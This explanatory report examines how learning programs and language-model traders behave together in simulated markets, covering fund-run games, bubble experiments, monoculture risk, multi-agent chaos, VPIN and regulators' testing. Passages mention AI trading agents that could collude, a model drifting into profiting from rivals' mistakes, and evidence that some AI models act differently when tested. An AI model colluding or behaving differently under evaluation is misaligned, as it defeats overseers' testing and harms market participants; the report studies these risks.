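In the simplest experiment, θ stayed the same throughout a session and the programs learned only from their own payoffs. They almost always ended up attacking when θ was well above 36, and rarely did when it was below. This is probably because early in training, each program's rival attacks at random half the time. An attack then earns θ/2 − 18 on average, which is positive only if θ is above 36.

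Yang contrasts this with a laboratory study of a similar game, in which pairs of people both attacked only 12% of the time. The comparison favours the programs, since a session normally ended only after their choices had stayed the same for 10,000 rounds, far more than people could play in a laboratory. The threshold rose from 36 to about 40 when the programs gave each new result ten times as much weight, and they rarely attacked at all when exploration ended very quickly. Yang therefore expects cheaper and longer training to make attacks more common.

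In further experiments, θ changed every round, and each program saw only its own imprecise signal of it. When signals were poor, the programs attacked less readily than theory predicts but more readily than people do. When signals were accurate, the programs could attack too readily and lose money on average. They also sometimes coordinated on random signals unrelated to θ.

Yang's two accounts of this work seem to conflict. Yang warns in the paper that AI traders may be more prone to crises, but cites it in workshop slides as evidence that Q-learning programs attack less often. The difference probably comes from the choice of benchmark. When information was poor, the programs attacked more often than people did but less often than theory predicts.

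### Runs on a fund

Caution can cause a crisis too. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper of the European Central Bank, simulated investors who can withdraw from a fund before its investments pay out. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them, all AI agents, decide whether to stay. An investor who leaves early gets 1. To pay this, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who remain bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets

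(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. Suppose θ is 0.7. If everyone stays, each gets 1.4, so staying is better than leaving. If the other 29 active investors leave, the one who stays gets only 0.92, so leaving is better. An investor's best choice therefore depends on what the others do whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

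Q-learning programs coordinated almost perfectly in this game. Within the uncertain range, they all left when θ was below a certain level and all stayed when it was above.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have made the same choices as before. Instead, the Q-learning programs left far too often, even when staying was better whatever the others did.

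Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone who has been burned once avoids the stove and never learns that it is usually cold. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 1.6 on average. With the learning rate of 0.1 used here, each default cuts the estimate for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 that leaving pays. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the programs trained for 500,000 rounds. Towards the end they explored less than 1% of the time, so a program that had stopped staying had few chances to correct its estimate.

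Anand and colleagues point out that the programs that traded too gently in the heavy-noise market had the same bias. Gentle trading raised both programs' profits, while leaving the fund reduced everyone's. Learning errors can therefore lead many programs to behave alike whether or not they benefit, which is another reason not to treat every shared error as collusion.

In both the currency game and the fund game, the programs affect one another through their payoffs, much as traders do when one sale leaves fewer bids for the next. The results are some evidence of how learning programs might behave in a panic. But neither game has a market price or an order book, so the results can't show how fast a price would fall or whether it would recover.

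Anand and colleagues also ran the fund game with a language model, DeepSeek's R1. It made a single decision from a description of the rules, without training on repeated rounds. Default risk hardly affected its choices, because it reasoned about average payoffs. But in the uncertain range, 30 copies of the model with the same instructions did not all make the same choice. The researchers found in the copies' written reasoning different expectations about what the others would do. When each copy received a slightly different private signal of θ, their expectations became more similar and their choices came close to the theoretical prediction.

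In its account of the work, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) calls language models "the safer choice" if stability is the main goal. That conclusion holds only for this game, in which one model decides once and never sees what the other investors did.

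## How do language models behave when they trade with one another?

In the fund game, each copy of DeepSeek's model made one decision and never saw a price. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models from five developers into a simulated market where they traded repeatedly and could see prices respond to their rivals' decisions. Most of the evidence on how language models trade with one another also comes from simulations.

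### A price made of forecasts

The simulation copies a laboratory experiment that the economist Cars Hommes and others ran with people and published in 2008. Six participants each advise a pension fund about one asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and cash earns 5% interest. At a price of 60, the dividend also yields 5%, so 60 is the asset's fundamental value.

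In each period, every participant forecasts the next period's price. A higher forecast makes that participant's fund want more of the asset, so the current price depends on the average forecast:

p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, but if they all forecast 80, the price is (80 + 3)/1.05, or 79.05, even though nothing about the asset has changed. Forecasts that are too high nearly come true because they raise the price by about 95% of their error.

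The missing 5% pulls the price back towards 60, but slowly. If everyone repeats the last price they saw, a price of 80 takes about 14 periods to get halfway back. Participants who follow a trend easily overwhelm this pull. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 80. Participants don't yet know the current price when they forecast the next one, so extending the trend means adding two steps of 10 and forecasting 100. The current price then rises to (100 + 3)/1.05, or 98.10, an increase of about 18 instead of 10. If everyone extends this steeper trend, the next price is 130.75.

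A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by 7 or more earns nothing. Participants therefore gain by predicting the price, whether or not that price makes sense. They know the dividend, the interest rate, past prices and their own record, but not the pricing formula, the number of other participants or what the others forecast. They can't communicate, so each model learns about the others' forecasts only through the price.

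The experiment rejects forecasts above 1,000, which keeps the price below about 955. Participants learn of the cap on forecasts only if they try to exceed it. The researchers gave the language models almost the same instructions that people had received, and asked them to justify each forecast in writing.

### Six copies of one model

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. These are the results for people and for nine of the 15 models:

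| Six participants | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 5 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 6 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
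| GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0 | 60 | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of the agents running on each made systematically biased forecasts.

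A price above 60 can be consistent with rational behaviour. Someone who buys at 100 receives a dividend of only 3%, but will still match the 5% on cash if the price rises to 102. If everyone expects that rise, it happens. With returns of 5%, a price of 100 would take more than 60 periods to reach 950. Groups of Qwen3-14B typically went from just above 60 to their peak in about seven periods. Saxena and colleagues tested the growth rates and found that nearly all of this model's bubbles grew faster than rational expectations could explain. Among the models that formed bubbles, o3 was the exception, as its bubbles grew faster than that in only one run of six.

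Saxena and colleagues think a model forms a bubble only if it is capable enough to extend an accelerating trend and makes aggressive forecasts. The most capable models in the experiment worked out the fundamental value instead, so the bubbles came from models of intermediate capability. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning and changed nothing else, the bubbles disappeared, which is direct evidence that reasoning matters for that model.

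Every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles or never did. Only the Gemini-3-Flash copies always made the same forecast as one another. Copies of the other models disagreed in some periods, but their disagreements did not change the group's outcome.

### Six different models

The researchers then built a market from six different models. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always formed bubbles among their own copies. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed near 60, and the other two, R1-Llama and Gemma, had made biased forecasts without forming bubbles. Over 50 runs that differed only in the random seed, the results varied widely:

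| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most of the volatility in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, with most of the volatility in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but unstable prices | 18% |
| No bubble, with prices mostly at or near 60 | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced them on their own. With this many runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 38% and 66%. The late bubbles matter most to anyone watching such a market, because prices could stay fairly calm for 25 periods and still form a bubble in the next 25.

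The two bubble-forming models could not have produced these prices alone. If the steady models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 655, even with the other four at the limit of 1,000. The price went well above that, so the steady models must have raised their forecasts.

### Why the steady models joined in

Saxena and colleagues placed one copy of Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting the fundamental value and later switched to following the trend.

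The rewards explain why, because once most participants follow a trend, joining them is the rational choice for a forecaster who wants to earn points. If all six models forecast 200, the price is about 193. If one forecasts 60 instead, the price is still about 171, and its forecast earns nothing if prices stay anywhere near that level.

The two models switched in different ways. GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and later used the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate, in its written justifications, what the other participants would forecast, and it based its own forecast on that estimate. Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 536 points per period over 15 runs, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini.

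Bubbles took about nine periods to peak when the group included GPT-5 Mini, compared with 6.6 when all six participants were Qwen3-14B. With Gemini-3-Flash, the higher earner of the two added forecasters, bubbles peaked in about six periods and also burst sooner.

Gemini-3-Flash had an advantage that may not carry over to real markets. It sometimes referred to the pricing formula in its justifications, although the formula was not in its instructions. When the researchers asked the models directly, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 could all identify the 2008 experiment, presumably because their training data described it. None knew how high the bubbles had gone, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the experiment does not drive their main results. That seems right for the bubbles, since Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising the experiment. But Gemini-3-Flash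 might not predict its rivals as well in a market whose rules it had never read about.

The switch could change the outcome of the fixed-rule crash simulations. In the Bank of England's model and in the one by Gao and colleagues, fundamental traders stop the fall because they always buy when the price is below their estimate of value. A language model in the same role might start buying at low prices, lose money while others keep selling, and then begin to sell too, which would remove the buying that was supposed to stop the fall.

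*Machine Spirits* can't show whether this would happen in a crash, because its participants submit forecasts rather than orders and have no capital to lose or holdings to sell. A participant who forecasts 900 just before a collapse has as much influence in the next period as before, whereas a trader who bought at 900 might be bankrupt. There is no order book that could run out of bids, and periods don't correspond to any length of real time. The results therefore apply more naturally to bubbles that build up over many rounds of decisions than to a flash crash like the one in sterling.

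### Are language models steadier than people?

Several earlier experiments suggested that language models would calm markets. Saxena and colleagues summarise four of them, all from 2025. Henning and others found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, as did Muntoni in a separate study. Wang and others found that newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value. Del Rio-Chanona, who also co-wrote *Machine Spirits*, and two colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could distinguish a market in which high forecasts raise the price from one in which they lower it, but that the models' behaviour varied little.

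These results are broadly consistent with the newer ones. Older and weaker models don't extend trends aggressively enough to start a bubble, and the most capable ones calculate the asset's fundamental value, so an experiment that uses only these two groups will find calm markets. *Machine Spirits* found calm markets with these groups too, but it added models of intermediate capability, and those formed bubbles. The earlier experiments also rarely mixed different models, so models that traded near the fundamental value had little reason to stop.

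Being steadier than people is also a low standard in this game, since five of the six human groups formed a bubble. Even the mixed groups of language models formed bubbles less often, in 52% of runs, although six human groups are too few for a firm comparison. None of these markets included both people and language models, although real markets would for some time.

### The monoculture argument

A monoculture is a market in which many traders rely on the same or very similar models. The worry is that their mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose 100 programs each typically order 10 shares too many or too few. If their errors are independent, many cancel out, and the combined error is typically about 100 shares. If they all make the same error, it is 1,000 shares. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the combined error from 100 to about 330 shares.

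Jonathan Hall, a former trader who was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described how a market might come to rely on one kind of trading program. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined a neural network called Val that estimates what assets are worth and trades when market prices differ from its estimates. If Val does better than people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave the market. Hall had seen this happen to traders who competed to react first to economic data. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a program, and it can absorb all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different kind.

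Borrowing makes the problem worse. As more money follows one strategy, its profits shrink, and funds borrow more to keep up their returns. Before interest, a fund that makes 2% on its assets earns 10% on its own capital if its assets are five times that capital. If competition cuts the 2% to 1%, the fund needs assets of ten times its capital to earn the same 10%. A 10% fall in the value of those assets would then wipe out its capital, compared with a 20% fall before.

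Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. It nearly collapsed in 1998, after other funds and banks had hired mathematicians to make similar trades. The quantitative funds of August 2007 are another precedent, if Khandani and Lo are right that those funds held many of the same shares because they used similar methods. People ran the funds in both cases, so a monoculture can form without AI.

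Hall called his forecast an intuition. He thought new AI models might make markets more diverse at first and less so later, though programs trained on different data or for different time horizons might stay diverse. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has since warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, and the Bank is studying such herding with the BIS and Germany's central bank, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also warned that "model monocultures" could make the financial system more vulnerable, according to the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*.

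In *Machine Spirits*, groups of identical models behaved consistently, which supports part of this argument, but whether they were stable depended on the model. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at exactly 60 in every run, while six copies of OLMO-Think produced a bubble every time. A market that relied on one model could therefore be very calm or very unstable.

The calm groups don't refute Hall, because the experiment left out the situation that worried him most. He was concerned about a shock unlike anything in a shared model's training, or a flaw in the model that made a tiny change in prices flip its advice from buying to selling. In the experiment, the fundamental value never changed, and any participant could calculate it from two numbers in the instructions. Six copies that agreed on the right answer under these conditions might still all make the same mistake under others.

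The results from the mixed groups weaken the common inference from the monoculture argument that variety will keep markets stable. Mistakes cancel out when they are independent, but the models in the mixed market reacted to one another's forecasts through the price, so their mistakes became correlated. About 41% of the average squared forecast error came from errors the group shared. However, the mixed market tested only one combination of six models. In the markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model, every run produced a bubble. We don't yet know which mixtures are stable, and the experiment is not evidence that a market with a single model would be safer.

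Firms that share a supplier may also be using different models, which can trade differently. OpenAI, for example, supplied both o3-mini, which formed a bubble in every run, and GPT-5 Mini, which never did. UK financial firms do rely on a few suppliers. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But that figure covers every use of AI, from coding to customer service, and is weak evidence that firms' trading agents would act alike. A faulty update from one supplier could still disrupt many firms at once.

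Copies of the same model can differ, as DeepSeek's did in the fund game. Saxena and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers fairly random, whereas Hall assumed that firms would set this randomness close to zero for trading. The level of randomness might matter as much as the number of models in use, because it affects how closely copies of one model agree.

Hall's 2024 speech described a second imaginary program, Flo, which predicts what other traders will do and ignores what assets are worth. Flo might learn that it profits most when markets are unstable, and so make shocks worse. Hall presented Val and Flo as separate programs, but in *Machine Spirits*, Gemini-3-Flash started out like Val and became more like Flo within a single run, because forecasting the fundamental value had stopped earning points. It began to profit from other traders' mistakes once its rivals started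 to follow trends, although nobody had built it to do so.

Hall returned to the subject in a speech published on 11 November 2026, as he was leaving the committee. He warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that he treated these agents as a new case of an old problem, in which someone hands decisions to another party whose aims differ from their own. This problem could arise in a market with many different models as well as in a monoculture. Hall did not call for new regulations.

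### How much real trading do they do?

Large regulated firms appear to give language models very little freedom to trade. The best evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), which reports on its survey with the FCA. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned uses.

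The firms described their own practices and may not represent the whole industry, but news reporting is consistent with their accounts. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local companies in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, 30% of respondents used AI agents in their business, including for some trading-related activities. "Trading-related" could mean anything from preparing research to placing orders, and the amount of human involvement varied.

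Trading programs may rely on machine learning even where figures for autonomous agents are low. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that firms were using neural networks to find trading signals, which they then wrote into more traditional algorithms. He also cited a Dutch survey in which firms that trade their own money widely used machine learning, but mostly simple statistical methods. A firm could therefore truthfully report having no autonomous AI agents even if a learned formula influences thousands of its orders a day.

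Language models can also affect prices through people who ask them for advice. Saxena and colleagues cite a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Among AI users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. If many of them receive the same suggestion, they could make similar trades even if no program places an order.

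The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. A CNA commentary that reports this conclusion argues that the committee was watching the wrong traders. The commentary's author, who studies rivers and had never traded, used an AI coding tool to build a trading program in six days. The program, which no survey of regulated firms would count, reads news, estimates probabilities with a language model and trades around the clock on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

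The commentary adds that bots reportedly hold 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets, according to an analytics firm. These figures are much less reliable than the surveys, and a bot may follow fixed rules rather than use a language model. But in October 2025, a project called Alpha Arena gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade by themselves in real markets. That is far too little to move the price of a heavily traded asset, but it could affect prices in a prediction market with few other traders.

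## Why does testing each program alone not predict the group?

Suppose two firms each test a fixed-rule program that sells when prices fall. For every 1% that the price drops, each program's selling pushes it down by another 0.6%. Alone, either program turns a 1% fall into a 2.5% fall, because each further drop triggers more selling and the total is 1%/(1 − 0.6). Both firms might accept that risk.

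When the two programs trade in the same market, both respond to every fall, so each drop of 1% leads to another of 1.2%. A 1% fall grows to 7.4% after five rounds and 26% after ten, and in the model it keeps growing without limit. Neither firm has changed its program or made a mistake in its test.

Programs with weaker responses are even harder to judge alone. A program that feeds back 0.09 of any fall looks harmless because it turns a 1% fall into a 1.1% fall. Ten such programs together turn the same 1% fall into a 10% fall, and with twelve the total fall again has no limit.

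A solo test can also make a program look more dangerous than it is in a group. A program whose selling turns each 1% price fall into a further 1.1% fall would cause a runaway fall by itself. If a rival buys enough to cancel 0.4 percentage points of that further fall, each 1% fall leads to only another 0.7%, and the total fall is limited to about 3.3 times the initial one.

### What a test on past prices leaves out

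Firms commonly backtest a trading program, which means running it on recorded prices to calculate what it would have earned. In the example, a backtest would not reveal even the program's own 0.6, because recorded prices don't respond to the program's trades. Suppose a share fell from 100 to 99 and traded at 99.50 a minute later. In the backtest, the program can sell heavily at 99 and the price a minute later will still be 99.50. In a live market, its sale might have pushed the price down to 98.40 and prevented the recovery.

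A firm can partly correct for this by adding an estimate of price impact, such as the square-root law, but an average like that will be too low when the order book is thin. The correction also leaves out the other program's 0.6. In the record, rivals were responding to that day's prices, not to the lower prices the new program would have caused.

To work out those missing responses, the firm would need to know its rivals' strategies. It can try to infer them from past trading, but the record doesn't reveal rules that have never been triggered. If a rival's program sells everything after a 5% fall, and the record contains no such fall, the firm can't infer that rule from it.

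Rivals can also change their strategies once the new program starts trading, because its orders affect the prices they learn from. Hammond and colleagues point out that methods designed for a single learning agent often ignore other agents' adaptation, or treat it as something the agent can't influence. They add that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although they will soon interact. The problem is worst for AI trading agents that keep learning, but it also affects fixed-rule programs if their owners rewrite the rules after losing money.

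A firm could expose the program to real rivals by testing it in the live market with a small amount of money. But small orders barely move the price, so the rivals would have little to respond to. Their response might appear only after the firm increased the program's budget.

### Many learners in one game

Children soon learn to play noughts and crosses without losing, and then have no reason to change how they play. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether players also settle on a fixed way of playing when games have many more possible moves. They simulated pairs of simple learners, not trading programs, in games with 50 possible moves and fixed, randomly chosen payoffs.

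Each learner keeps a score Q for every move and updates all its scores after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the rival's current strategy

The learner chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score. α sets how quickly the learner forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours moves with high scores. With β at 0.01, a move that scores 100 points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

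Some pairs of learners settled on fixed strategies, others cycled, and many became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until the outcomes had nothing in common. Pairs usually settled when one learner's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly. Chaos was common when their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories.

In one chaotic game, moves became very likely in short bursts, separated by long periods when their probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷². Testing the learners during a quiet period would give no sign of the moves that later dominated. Galla and Farmer also saw a game follow a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settle.

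*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, by Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), extended the model to larger groups. They could simulate only two to five players, because the payoff tables grow so fast that a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion numbers. For larger groups they relied on a mathematical approximation for games with very many moves. When players' payoffs are unrelated, it predicts that learning settles only if

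α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. With β at 0.01, two players settle if they forget half of what they have learned within about 42 rounds. Ten players have to forget half within about 14 rounds, and 101 players within about four. The faster they have to forget, the less they can learn from experience.

When players' payoffs always add up to zero, any forgetting is enough for learning to settle between two players, but with three or more, learning becomes chaotic if memories are long enough. When players' interests are aligned, long memories instead produce several possible stable outcomes. The starting point determines which one the group reaches, so a single test would show only one of them.

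Hammond and colleagues write in their review of this research that chaos can become the norm as the number of agents increases, though as of early 2025 they knew of no case of this in the most advanced AI systems. They also describe work in which changing how much the learners explore abruptly changed which outcomes were stable. A routine update to one trading program might similarly change how a whole group behaves, and testing the updated program alone would not show this.

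### How much of this applies to markets?

Galla and Farmer thought financial markets were a likely place for chaos, because traders have a huge number of possible moves and take years to learn. In their chaotic games, payoffs fluctuated wildly for a while and then became calm, much as market prices do. This resemblance is weak evidence of chaos in markets, since the crash simulations with fixed-rule programs produced the same pattern.

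The random payoffs are probably the largest difference between these games and a market. In these games, the payoffs of any two moves are unrelated, whereas in a market an order for 101 shares earns almost the same as an order for 100. A program can therefore learn about one order from the other, which might make it easier for traders to settle.

The learners also update their scores for moves they did not choose, as if a trader knew what every other possible order would have earned. Sanders and colleagues expect complicated behaviour to be more common without this information, because the learners' results would be noisier. They studied only one family of learning methods.

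The Q-learning programs that Dou and colleagues studied did reach stable strategies in a simulation much closer to a market, but they took at least 20 million rounds. The theory matters for fixed-rule programs and frozen AI trading agents only if their owners keep changing them in response to rivals.

Chaotic strategies are also different from a crash, and these games have no price or order book. The theory is a good reason not to assume that a group of learning programs will settle, but a regulator cannot learn from it how often a real group would fail to settle or how that would affect prices.

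### Forecasting a crash from order flow

If testing individual programs can't predict a crash, regulators could watch trading across the whole market for signs of danger. The best-known attempt is VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) presents it as a useful indicator of volatility in the near future. VPIN uses real trading records and covers all kinds of traders together.

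The reasoning is that heavily one-sided orders suggest better-informed traders are at work, which can lead market makers to withdraw their offers.

For E-minis, VPIN divides trading into blocks of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. It estimates how many contracts in each block were traded because a buyer started the trade and how many because a seller did. If the figures are 26,000 and 14,000, the imbalance is 12,000/40,000, or 0.3. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 blocks.

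VPIN's inventors reported that it had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, two minutes before the large sale began. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated it from records of every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010, and found that it reached a record that day only after the crash was over. Just before the crash, VPIN was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off about once a month.

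Andersen and Bondarenko trace the late peak to how VPIN sorts trades. The original version counts all of a minute's trades as purchases if the price rose during that minute, and as sales if it fell. Suppose buyers and sellers each start half the trades in a block. If the block takes ten minutes to fill, some minutes count as buying and others as selling, so they partly cancel out. If it fills within one minute, the whole block counts as one-sided, with an imbalance of 1. Between about 2:40 and 2:55 p.m., trading was so heavy that blocks filled in less than a minute, so VPIN had to rise whether or not orders were really one-sided.

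A later version of VPIN estimates the imbalance from the size of price changes, which creates a different problem. Volatile periods tend to continue, so a measure that rises after large price moves will appear to predict more of them, even if it contains no information about who is trading. After accounting for current volume and volatility, Andersen and Bondarenko found no sign that VPIN improved forecasts.

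In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they did not draw. They also argued that VPIN had stayed higher than 99% of its past values for more than an hour before the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko answered that they had tested both versions of VPIN. By their calculation, the original version was higher than 95.3% of its past values an hour before the crash and 98.5% when the crash began, and the later version ranked lower at both times.

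VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so it can pass even a 99% level on more than 1% of days. The later version did so on about 3% of days, or eight times a year. VPIN's inventors had suggested that regulators might halt trading at the 90% level, which the later version passed on about one day in six.

The critique is convincing on the main claim, because VPIN's record high came too late to serve as a warning. It also weakens VPIN as evidence that the market was unusually fragile before the crash. The shrinking order book, which regulators measured directly, is better evidence. Andersen and Bondarenko found that when they let purchases and sales cancel out across blocks, sellers became increasingly dominant from about 1 p.m. But they could not say whether this would help predict a fall or only describe one already under way.

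Even an accurate measure of order flow could miss the danger in the two-program example, because neither program sells until the price falls. To learn what they would do together, someone has to test how they respond to a fall.

### Testing programs together

A regulator could catch the problem in the two-program example without running the programs together. It could ask each firm how much its program would sell after a 1% fall, add up the answers, and estimate how far the total would move the price. This works if each program follows a fixed rule and sells in proportion to the fall. It fails if a program suddenly sells much more at a certain price, as stop-loss orders do, or changes its behaviour in response to rivals.

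For those programs, the regulator would need a simulated market whose prices react to every order. It would also need many runs of each group, since the same six language models formed a bubble in only about half of their 50 runs. Twenty programs can form 38,760 different groups of six, and testing each group 50 times would take almost two million runs. Any update to a program could make some of those results out of date. The regulator would therefore have to test a sample of groups and concentrate on those it considered most dangerous.

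Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against varied rivals, including hostile ones, and checking how well the results match what happens in real use. Central banks already have some experience simulating markets of simple programs. *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a Bank of England working paper, describes these simulations as an effective addition to the banks' other tools, though with room for improvement.

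The Bank has also run multi-round exercises in which financial firms learn of one another's actions and respond. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) argues that AI makes this work more important and should transform how central banks do it. In April 2026, after a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, Breeden told lawmakers that tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to a Reuters report, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026).

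The main experiment is *Project Logos*, which the BIS launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of fixed-rule programs. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's BIS poster, they will also examine whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. At the end of August, the BIS still described the project as ongoing and had posted no results on its project page.

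Logos could show whether language models with the same information buy and sell the same assets, and which design features make this more likely. It is less suited to explaining a flash crash, because choosing a portfolio is much slower than placing and cancelling orders within milliseconds.

Language models may also behave differently in a simulation than they would with real money. Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models act differently when tested, and several models recognised the 2008 experiment that *Machine Spirits* copied. The BIS describes simulated asset managers rather than copies of the programs that firms use. How well the results apply to real markets will depend on how closely the simulated managers resemble those programs, which firms have strong reasons to keep secret.

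## What do trading firms keep secret, and who may look?

Trading firms keep four main things secret: source code, parameters, trained models and positions. Source code is the text of a program as its programmers wrote it. Parameters are the settings the program runs with, such as the 9% of volume that the fund company chose in 2010. A trained model is the set of numbers that a learning program has built up from data. Positions are what the firm currently owns or owes.

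A rival that learns a profitable strategy can copy it. Suppose a firm's program earns $10,000 a day by buying shares that have briefly fallen too far. If three rivals start doing the same, the four firms share the profit. The total profit also shrinks, because their competing purchases push the price back up sooner.

A rival can also trade against the strategy. Suppose it discovers that a program will sell 50,000 shares if the price drops to $95. When the price is just above that, the rival sells 10,000 borrowed shares at an average of $95.10, which pushes the price down to $95. The program then sells, which lowers the price further, and the rival buys back its 10,000 shares at an average of $94.30, making $8,000. To plan this, the rival had to know both the program's rule and the program's position.

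Secrecy therefore partly protects other investors, since a rival that knew the rule would have a reason to start a fall in prices. Copying can also leave many firms with the same holdings, as probably happened to quantitative funds in 2007. But neither problem arises if a regulator examines a program and keeps what it learns secret. The dispute has mostly been about when a regulator may examine a program and how safely it would store what it takes.

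### The programmer who took the code

Sergey Aleynikov earned $400,000 a year writing code for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system. In 2009 he accepted an offer of more than $1 million a year from Teza Technologies, a new firm that planned to build its own system. On his last day at Goldman he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code to a server in Germany. The code included some trading algorithms and much of the software that moved data around the system. He said he had wanted the open-source software mixed in with the bank's own.

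The FBI arrested him within a month. At his bail hearing, a federal prosecutor said the bank had raised the possibility that someone who knew how to use the program could manipulate markets with it.

A jury convicted him in 2010 and a judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2012. It ruled that the law on stolen goods covered only physical things, and the uploaded code wasn't physical. The law on trade secrets, as then written, covered only products made for interstate commerce, and Goldman had never intended to sell or license its system. Congress changed the trade secrets law later that year.

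New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible" copy of secret scientific material. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015, the trial judge threw out the verdict, and an appeals court restored it. New York's highest court agreed with the appeals court in 2018, reasoning that the copy was tangible because code stored on a server's drive takes up physical space.

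The judges disagreed about whether code is a physical thing, but nobody disputed that Goldman was entitled to keep the code secret. None of these courts had to decide whether the program was safe for the market.

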